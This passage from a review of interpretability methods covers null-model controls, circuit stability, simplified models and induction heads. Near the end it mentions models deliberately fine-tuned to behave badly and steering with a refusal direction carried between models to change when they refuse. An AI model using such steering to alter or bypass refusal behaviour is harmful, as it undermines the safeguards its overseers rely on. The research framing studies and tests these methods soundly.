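| Raising the effective learning rate can trigger grokking | One-block transformer with a fixed norm, on modular addition | Does not explain most of the delay in the clamped MLP |
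| Mixing activations delays grokking, even with the norm matched | One-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 | The role of entropy in the delay is unproven |

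## Repeat the analysis on untrained networks and with other settings

A finding about a network's internals can come from the network, its training or the method used to study it. Two checks help isolate the method's contribution. One is to run the same analysis on a null model, a comparison case without the claimed mechanism, such as a network with random weights. The other is to repeat the analysis on the original network with different settings that a competent researcher could equally well have chosen. Neither check requires retraining, so both are feasible for large models.

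### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations. A scan measures thousands of spots, and the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. If 10,000 spots contain only noise, about 500 will pass a test at the 5% level.

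*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports the same kind of false positive in a language model. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several directions in activation space correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations, but such a correction is not always enough. A probe on a random network can do far better than guessing, because the network still gives each word its own consistent activations. The probe can learn that the activations for "dreadful" predict bad reviews.

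The remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher randomises the weights B times, repeats the whole analysis on each random network and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Each added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks.

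Suppose a probe on a trained network classifies 80% of 1,000 reviews correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the result is about 19 standard errors above chance. The researcher trains the same probe on 20 untrained networks with random weights. They average 76%, and one of them reaches 81%. The p-value is 2/21, or 0.095, so the evidence that training helped is weak. If no untrained network had reached 80%, the p-value would have been 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 networks.

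*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each.

| Task and model | What the researchers randomised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews, BERT | All weights | Every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from the random networks |
| Parts of speech, BERT | All weights | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
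| Location of places from their names, Pythia-160M | All layers, but not the word embeddings | The final layers clearly beat the random networks |

In the third task, a probe on the embeddings alone predicted about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a probe on the output of random layers predicted about 38%. So much of the apparent map of the world is already in the embeddings, and the trained layers add a smaller, though statistically clear, improvement.

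The test alone does not solve the multiple-comparisons problem from the original salmon study, because testing 12 layers at the 5% level gives 12 chances of a false positive. With a standard correction, a layer would need a p-value of at most 0.05/12 ≈ 0.004 to count as significant, which takes at least 239 random networks. Comparing only the best layer's score from each network, trained or random, takes fewer. The shuffling test for similarity between networks uses the same idea.

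### Which null suits which claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of null besides random weights, each suited to a different claim.

| Null model | What it leaves intact | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Training produced this structure |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The above, plus the word vectors | The layers computed this, and did not just pass it on |
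| One block of layers re-initialised | The rest of the network | This block contributes |
| Activations rotated at random | Everything a linear probe can read | Single neurons are meaningful |
| A partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned by that point | This emerged later in training |
| Shuffled labels | The activations | The probe found more than it could by fitting noise |

A null that doesn't suit the claim can make a sound result look insignificant. For example, rotating the activations does not change how well an ordinary linear probe can do, so the probe would always score as high on the rotated activations as on the originals, and p would be close to 1. But rotation is a good null for a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes them together.

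A trained network's result still has value when random networks also score highly. In the invented example, a probe can read sentiment from the trained network with 80% accuracy. The comparison only rules out crediting training with the full 30 points above guessing, because the average random network scores just four points lower. The trained network might still use the information behind the other 26 points, since a network can use information that its inputs already supply. Testing whether it does requires an intervention.

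### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each of a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a learned set. The set often contains tens of thousands of features, so researchers use a language model to describe and score them. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short explanation. It then sees passages with some words marked and has to tell, using only that explanation, whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. A feature scores well if the explanation lets the model do this accurately.

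In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on three random versions of each model: one with the original starting weights, one with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one with new random weights combined with the trained embeddings. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

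In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for the random versions were close to those for the trained model, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as accurately. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control where a word got a new random vector each time it occurred. A good score therefore seems to require that a word always has the same input vector, but not that the network has learned anything.

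Features in the random networks tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small", which made them easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activity over words, which is zero when the feature responds to only one word. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the random ones. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many words and still had an accurate explanation.

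Heap and colleagues offer a partial reason why random networks do so well. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random layer W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which has the same few active features pointing in new directions. An autoencoder can recover these features even though the layer has computed nothing of interest. In simulations, the activations of random networks with a ReLU were sometimes sparser than the inputs.

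Other evidence suggests that autoencoders do find more in trained models than in untrained ones, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They cite a study of one-layer transformers in which the scores did separate trained from random networks, and another in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in chess models after training. The problem is with the average score, which was also insensitive to how well an autoencoder reconstructed the activations. A very small autoencoder did this much worse than the standard one, but its features got similar scores.

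Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with ones that kept some of their weights at or near their random starting values. The fully trained ones reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at isolating a concept in a single feature in 21 of 30, and at changing the model's behaviour through edits in 20 of 30. With three seeds per group, the other comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. Still, good performance on these tasks is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features if a partly random one does nearly as well.

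### Earlier controls for saliency maps and probes

The random-network check is older than sparse autoencoders. Adebayo and colleagues proposed it for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If a map explains what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights should change the map. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a map based on gradients is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers all at once, progressively or one layer at a time, and also trained networks on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, were insensitive to the weights and the training data.

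*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result for guided backpropagation depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object in trained networks and produced visibly different maps for random ones. When an image contains a single object, trained and random networks may both give maps that outline it, so similar maps provide little evidence about the method.

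Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used a more specific null in *Feature salience*. They trained classifiers on pictures of cats and dogs with a translucent watermark. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and absent in the third. Networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal.

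Five saliency methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups, including the networks that had never seen it in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while the watermark's meaning in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, gave similar maps. Someone who saw only the first group would have concluded from the maps that the networks relied on the watermark, which was true, but the maps were not good evidence for it. A network trained without the watermark was the useful comparison here, because random weights would also have removed everything else the network had learned.

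For probes, the early worry was that a powerful probe could learn a task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and trained the same probe to predict it. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it may largely be memorising words. In "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

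Two later papers question whether success on the control task must be due to the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompted the language model reached 74% on random labels. It was the least selective probe tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but a comparison with random models suggested the opposite. One explanation is that the activations identify the word, so any label attached to it is easy to read from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it a single label, so memorising the vocabulary is the best strategy. Its authors still agree that probes need controls.

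*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper uses two controls to address this. One gives all activations at a position the same random label, to measure how much a probe can learn from position. The other shuffles the true labels within each position, to test whether the probe can tell successes from failures at the same point. All 50 main probes beat the second control. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

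### How researchers find and score circuits

Circuit discovery involves more choices than probing. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge connects two nodes if one reads what the other wrote to the residual stream. One standard version of this graph for GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

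To score an edge, researchers run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with different names. They then repeat the original run but send the activation from the corrupted run along that edge. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" falls from 3.0 to 2.1, the effect of the edge is −0.9. They average each edge's effect over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest average effects.

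Measuring every edge's effect exactly takes two runs per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small and 100 prompts. Most studies therefore estimate the effect from gradients. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in activation between two prompts by the gradient of the output, and a refinement averages the gradient over several points between those prompts. Another method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time and keeps each removal if the output hardly changes. If two edges do the same job, ACDC may delete whichever it tests first, which makes the other essential.

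The usual test of a circuit is to corrupt every edge outside it and see whether the model still gives the right answer. Some studies use a more lenient rule and leave all of a node's outgoing edges intact if any of them is in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the largest model tested, the lenient rule raised the accuracy of one set of edges by 85 percentage points.

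Researchers measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 200 edges each that share 100 have an overlap of 100/300, or 0.33. Two random circuits of that size in GPT-2 small would have an overlap of about 0.003.

### How much circuits change with the data and the method

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate, like an average from a survey, and measure how much it varies. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was about half the mean effect. When the effect was estimated from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

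Averaging over prompts reduces this noise but does not remove it. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean. An edge within 10% of the cut-off can then easily fall on either side of it, and a network with thousands of edges may have many such edges.

The researchers drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each sample. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8. Overlap was higher for newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80), and they interpret this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust. But new datasets should vary at least as much as resampled ones of the same size, so their higher overlap may come from another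 difference between the experiments. The paraphrases also covered only two of the three tasks.

Changing the method had a larger effect. On one task, where the model must name a year later than a given one, two sets of options gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. On the task with Mary and John, two circuits shared only one edge out of 14, but this is weaker evidence about good circuits, because every circuit found for that task in that model disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

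Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Instability means the estimate changes from sample to sample, which more data or a better estimator might reduce. Non-identifiability means several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Their results are consistent with both. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses instability with a method that guarantees the same circuit under small changes to the set of examples, but that circuit could still be one of several that fit equally well.

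### A grid of 15,840 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would draw the same conclusion from the same model. The motivation was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale combined options for seven kinds of setting, including the search method, the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. The plan, fixed in advance, covered the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small.

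One search method crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short claim about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The measure of disagreement is the chance that two analyses picked at random give different claims:

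disagreement = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of analyses and n the number that give a particular claim. If six analyses out of ten give one claim and four give another, disagreement is 1 − (30 + 12)/90 = 0.53.

In the study, disagreement was 73.2%. The most common claim, made in 41% of analyses, was a distributed circuit in the early layers, followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers, at 28%. Disagreement was still 59.4% with the evaluation metric, the most influential setting, held constant.

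Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes. Over all analyses, the discovered circuits looked less stable than the random ones, with disagreement of 0.73 against 0.68. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits looked more stable, with disagreement of 0.27 against 0.42.

Circuit size confounds the first comparison. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so it always gives the same claim. Such sets make up 45% of the random circuits, and they lower the overall disagreement for a reason unrelated to how the model works. A breakdown by size shows that the second comparison also needs care.

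| Edges in the circuit | Number of circuits | Disagreement, discovered | Disagreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

The discovered circuits are more stable than random ones up to 200 edges, but not from 500 to 2,000, where random circuits nearly always lead to the same claim. The average of 0.27 depends mostly on the smallest and largest circuits, since those with 10 edges make up 53% of the equal-sized pairs and those with 10,000 make up 36%. At 10,000 edges, every circuit, discovered or random, leads to the same claim. The safest conclusion is that small discovered circuits carry information that random ones lack, but that their claims still often disagree.

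Another reason for doubt is that a third of the circuits have only 10 of the 32,491 edges, and the lowest accuracy Mahale reports is 51%. That is no better than guessing if the test is which of the two names scores higher, as is usual for this task. Each setting may be defensible, but an analyst who saw such a circuit would probably not report it. Disagreement among circuits that pass a reasonable accuracy test would be a fairer measure of how much two competent analysts' conclusions would differ.

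### Different circuits with the same function

Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with low overlap often do the same thing, which would make the low overlap matter less. Their task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as A B C D … A B C, where the next item is D. They kept the task and the search method (ACDC) fixed and changed only how common the words were. They used four ranges of word frequency and one mixed control, with three samples of each, and found 75 circuits across five Pythia models.

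Circuits for different frequency ranges had an average overlap of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from two searches within the same range overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more, so most of the variation was noise in the search. When the researchers tested circuits on words from the other ranges, average accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. When the researchers swapped activations between prompts with common and rare words, these models nearly always gave the answer that matched the new activations.

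A positive control makes the result more convincing. The group trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that copies from the prompt and one that uses a memorised table. In six of them, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The same search then found a circuit for each rule, and these circuits overlapped little (0.21) and did not transfer. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small networks built to have them.

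The agreement that Makou and colleagues report between circuits is weaker evidence, because the circuits' accuracy could account for most of it. Pairs of circuits agree about whether the answer is right on 78% to 93% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right 87% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77%. In the largest model, circuits found with common words also scored only 72% on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

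Mahale's reply to this study uses a version of that correction for chance. In the GPT-2 grid, pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but their accuracies alone would produce agreement on about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.603 − 0.597)/(1 − 0.597), or about 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
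|---|---|---|
| What varied | Search method, ablation, metric and other settings | Word frequency and the sample of prompts |
| Models | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Typical overlap | 0.04 (median) | 0.37 to 0.76 (averages between frequency ranges) |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 51% to 95%, rising with size | At least 80% of the full model's, except in the smallest model |

The two results are compatible. Running one good method on slightly different data can give interchangeable circuits, while different methods and thresholds give circuits that differ in what they can do. Kappa cannot show whether the accurate circuits in Mahale's grid share a mechanism, because two circuits that are each right 95% of the time differ only in rare errors. Testing that would require running the transfer and swapping experiments on circuits from different methods. Makou and colleagues took a step toward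 this with a gradient-based method, which selected largely different edges. They again found no consistent advantage for circuits on their own frequency range, though the gradient-based circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy.

### Must an explanation be unique?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique if two different circuits both reproduce its performance within a set tolerance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how this can happen in a model with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating either node (setting it to 0) while keeping the other leaves the output equal to X, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model exactly.

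A further intervention can identify the right circuit, but preferring the smallest one can't, because {A} and {B} are the same size and play identical roles. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} predicts every result. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

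One side of the debate holds that a trained network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. On this view, if researchers find several equally good circuits, their work is unfinished. Mahale adds that an audit is only worth paying for if a second auditor would reach the same conclusion. Even at its most lenient, Mahale's criterion requires at least 80% of defensible analyses to agree, and the most common claim in the grid had 41%.

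The other side treats explanations as simplified models that are good or bad for a purpose, such as predicting errors or changing behaviour. Two different explanations can then both be accurate, like a road map and a railway map of the same city. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this side, on the condition that researchers state what they want to explain and which kinds of explanation they allow. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report the whole set. They should also test usefulness against a null model, since an explanation that helps with a task may help no more than one derived from a random network.

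For many purposes, the two sides recommend the same experiments. In the example with A and B, knowing either circuit is enough to predict the output on ordinary inputs. But someone who knows only about A will fail to switch the behaviour off, because B still works. The existence of a second circuit is therefore compatible with the claim that the first is sufficient, but not with the claim that removing the first will remove the behaviour.

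Control also requires that an edit leave other behaviour unchanged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested whether circuits recur across examples of a task and whether removing them damages that task more than others. Circuits made of whole components recurred, but removing them harmed other tasks just as much. Removing circuits made of individual neurons did far more damage to their own task than to others, but few of the neurons recurred from example to example. Both kinds of circuit had passed the usual test, which checks that removing a circuit harms the task it came from.

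## Test whether a result from a simplified model carries over

Many of the tests so far are practical only in small or simple networks, and large models are hard to analyze, so researchers often study a simpler substitute. This may be a copy of the network with fewer dimensions, a much smaller network, or a network trained to show a particular trait. Each can behave like the original in the cases a researcher checks but still work differently internally.

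### Reduced copies

An attention layer consists of parallel units called heads. Each head compares a query, a list of numbers computed at the current position, with a key for each earlier position, and attends most where the match is strongest. Keys and queries often have 32 or 64 dimensions, too many to visualize, so researchers keep only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most and describe the pattern they see. Their description fits a simplified copy of the network in which the head uses only those directions.

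Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, built simplified copies of neural networks and ran them. One task was to complete sequences from a Dyck language, which consists of properly nested brackets, in this case of 20 types. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}". The networks were two-layer transformers, and the second layer looked for the most recent unmatched opening bracket. In the training data, brackets were nested at most 10 deep.

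The copy with only four dimensions left in the second layer's keys and queries matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still right nearly every time, but the copy often disagreed with it. A copy with eight dimensions did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

The simplified copies can fail because the method ranks directions by how much they vary on a sample of training data, and a direction that varies little can still matter. Suppose one direction separates odd depths from even ones and accounts for 99% of the variation, while another separates depth 9 from depth 11 and accounts for 1%. Dropping the second direction hardly matters in shallow sentences but causes errors in deep ones. The real copies similarly kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even,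 and lost finer distinctions that the original model used on new patterns.

A simplified copy can also be more accurate than the original. Friedman and colleagues made another copy that put all its attention on the best-matching bracket, without reducing any dimensions. It matched the original on unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on sentences with deeper nesting, where the original scored about 75%. The original often gave the right bracket the most attention but spread the rest over wrong ones. If the right bracket gets 40% and three brackets of one wrong type get 20% each, the model can predict the wrong type because its total is 60%. The copy removes that error, so anyone who relied on it would overestimate the original's accuracy on deep nesting.

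Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one head at a time. For one head, the simplified copy agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in languages absent from training. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because nearby text in real code also helps predict the right bracket.

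Choosing the simplified model's directions from more varied data might narrow the gaps between it and the original, although features with little variation could still get lost. A more direct check is to run the simplified model on the kind of input the claim is about. Comparing accuracy is not enough, since the simplified model can be right where the original is wrong.

### Induction heads in small and large models

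A small network is harder to check than a reduced copy of the large one because it wasn't designed to give the same answers. The best-studied example involves in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in its prompt without changes to its weights.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that most in-context learning comes from induction heads. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that passes information about each token to the next position.

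"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. If a model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 between the two, the score is 0.4. Across 34 transformers, the score rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, just as induction heads formed. Ordinary one-layer transformers cannot form these heads, and their score stayed low. Changing the architecture so that one layer could perform induction raised the score. In small models without MLP blocks, ablations showed that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

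Olsson and colleagues did not ablate the largest models. They described their evidence for those models as correlational and named a possible confounder. Networks might learn to combine layers at the point in training when induction heads form, which would make the heads possible and also improve in-context learning in other ways.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran ablations on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to compare induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact description of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's worked examples, which obscured the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

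Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores. But heads in each group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's score, so ablating one group can partly disable the other. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on prompts with ten worked examples fell more than when they removed random heads. Sparing the top function-vector heads eliminated this extra drop in models with over a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

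They also repeated the ablations with Olsson and colleagues' measure, which gave a different result.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| They form early in training | Supported | Supported |
| They make later tokens easier to predict | Strong evidence without MLP blocks; little effect in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models | Supported above 345 million parameters, where they matter more than function-vector heads, though less clearly as size grows |
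| They drive learning from worked examples | About as important as function-vector heads at 70 million parameters | No more important than random heads above 1 billion, once function-vector heads are spared |

Induction heads are still a common structure that helps predict later text, but they are probably not the main reason large models learn from examples. Yin and Steinhardt think the conflict with earlier work comes mainly from the change of metric, and less from model size or the overlap between heads.

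Their comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they selected these heads for their effect on answers to prompts with examples but selected induction heads for their attention pattern on random tokens. Testing on tasks not used for selection reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Many function-vector heads also start out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. As with selective neurons, an ablation after training cannot show whether the network needed the earlier structure to learn.

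Besides size, the way a model gets its depth can change the result. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared models of the 3-billion-parameter class trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One had 36 separate layers from the start, one grew to that depth by duplicating layers during training, and one ran some of its layers twice. Removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the first, both on prompts with examples and on later tokens. Function-vector heads also remained important.

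The same attention pattern can also have different effects in models of similar size. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports very high induction scores in eight small models. Removing the top induction head clearly reduced copying from the prompt in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but had a weak or undetectable effect in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage, so the head was only part of the mechanism.

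Larger models may also compensate more. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that promote them, found that induction scores changed in mostly the same direction across the heads of Pythia-14M. In Pythia-160M, some heads became stronger as others weakened. An experiment on one head in a small model can therefore have a bigger effect than the same experiment would have in a larger model.

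### Toy models of superposition

Some simplified models are not language models at all. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Their networks compress a list of artificial features x and then rebuild it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

A network with two features, one dimension, weights of 1 and −1, and b = 0 stores the single number x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the network stores 0.8 and rebuilds (0.8, 0). If only the second is active, at 0.8, it stores −0.8 and rebuilds (0, 0.8). It fails only when both are active, because they partly or fully cancel. If each is independently active 1% of the time, both are active in one case out of 10,000, so sharing the dimension adds very little error on average.

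In toy models of how networks store features, the experimenter decides what the features are, how often they are active and how much each matters, and the network only has to store them. A language model also has to compute with its features, and nobody has a full list of them. This makes the toy models' most detailed predictions, about the angles between stored features, hard to test in language models.

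The broader prediction is that a language model's activations are sums of a few active features from a very large set. Sparse autoencoders trained on language models find thousands of features that people can interpret, but this is only weak evidence for the prediction. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can get similar interpretability scores.

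Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, cite the toy models as evidence that feature directions remain stable as networks grow, and expect an intervention found in a model with 1 billion parameters to work in one with 70 billion. The equation alone does not support stable directions. Rotating the stored activations replaces W with RW, and (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW, so the network behaves exactly as before even though its features point in different directions. At most, the angles between features would carry over, and using a direction from one model in another would require a map between their activations. A larger language model may also learn more features instead of giving the old ones more room.

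### Models altered on purpose

To study a rare or dangerous trait, researchers often create it by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). They may train a model on false facts about baking, or on risky financial advice that makes it behave badly in general. These models, called model organisms, are useful for testing interpretability methods because the researcher knows what the method should find.

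Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this training can make the answer too easy to find. They studied 33 such models, built from seven base models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

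δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

δ revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false baking facts, the top result of translating δ into words was "Culinary". Adding a multiple of δ to the model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

The researchers then asked a language model, acting as an investigator, to identify the subject of each model's fine-tuning. Given these results and five test prompts, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an investigator that had 50 prompts but not the results. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no detectable trace, so a method that finds a trait in a model organism may fail on a model that acquired a similar trait in ordinary training.

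Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by preparing to predict text about baking, whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as overfitting would imply. Fine-tuning had changed the third model's activations so much that replacing them along almost any direction did some harm.

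Minder and colleagues' main remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the trace, and with equal amounts the investigator no longer reliably identified the subject. However, the model may then learn the intended trait less well. This was most noticeable in Llama 3.2 1B, which learned the false facts less firmly. Using fewer fine-tuning documents had a similar drawback, and suppressing the unwanted concept during training helped only a little. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible while checking that the model still has the trait, but they do not rule out other artefacts.

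Mixing also doesn't show whether a method detects the trait or only the topic. A useful control for the model trained on risky financial advice would be a model trained on the same amount of sound financial advice. If a method flags both models, it is detecting the topic of finance rather than the trait.

### Directions carried between models

Some findings do carry over. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved directions in activation space between 11 models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One was a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.

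Two models' activations have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. The researchers therefore ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one set of activations to the other. They sent the first model's refusal direction through the map, added the result to the second model's activations and compared the effect with that of the second model's own direction:

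recovery = (refusals with the carried direction − refusals with none) / (refusals with its own direction − refusals with none)

If a model normally refuses no harmless requests, but refuses 80% of them with its own direction and 43% with the carried one, recovery is 43/80, or 54%. Average recovery over 100 pairs was also 54% when the researchers fitted the map on 5,400 ordinary questions. It rose to 102% when they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data. Random directions recovered at most 1%. This control is essential because Armstrong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which random directions changed behaviour about as much as carried ones.

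A map can carry over only the parts of a direction along which its fitting data vary. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and activations on the fitting prompts vary only along the first coordinate. The fit then cannot determine where the second coordinate should go, so the map carries over only 0.6 of the direction's length. Armstrong and colleagues use this share, slightly adjusted for the fitting method, as a coverage score. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 averaged 99% recovery, while those with coverage below 0.8 averaged 4%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2%.

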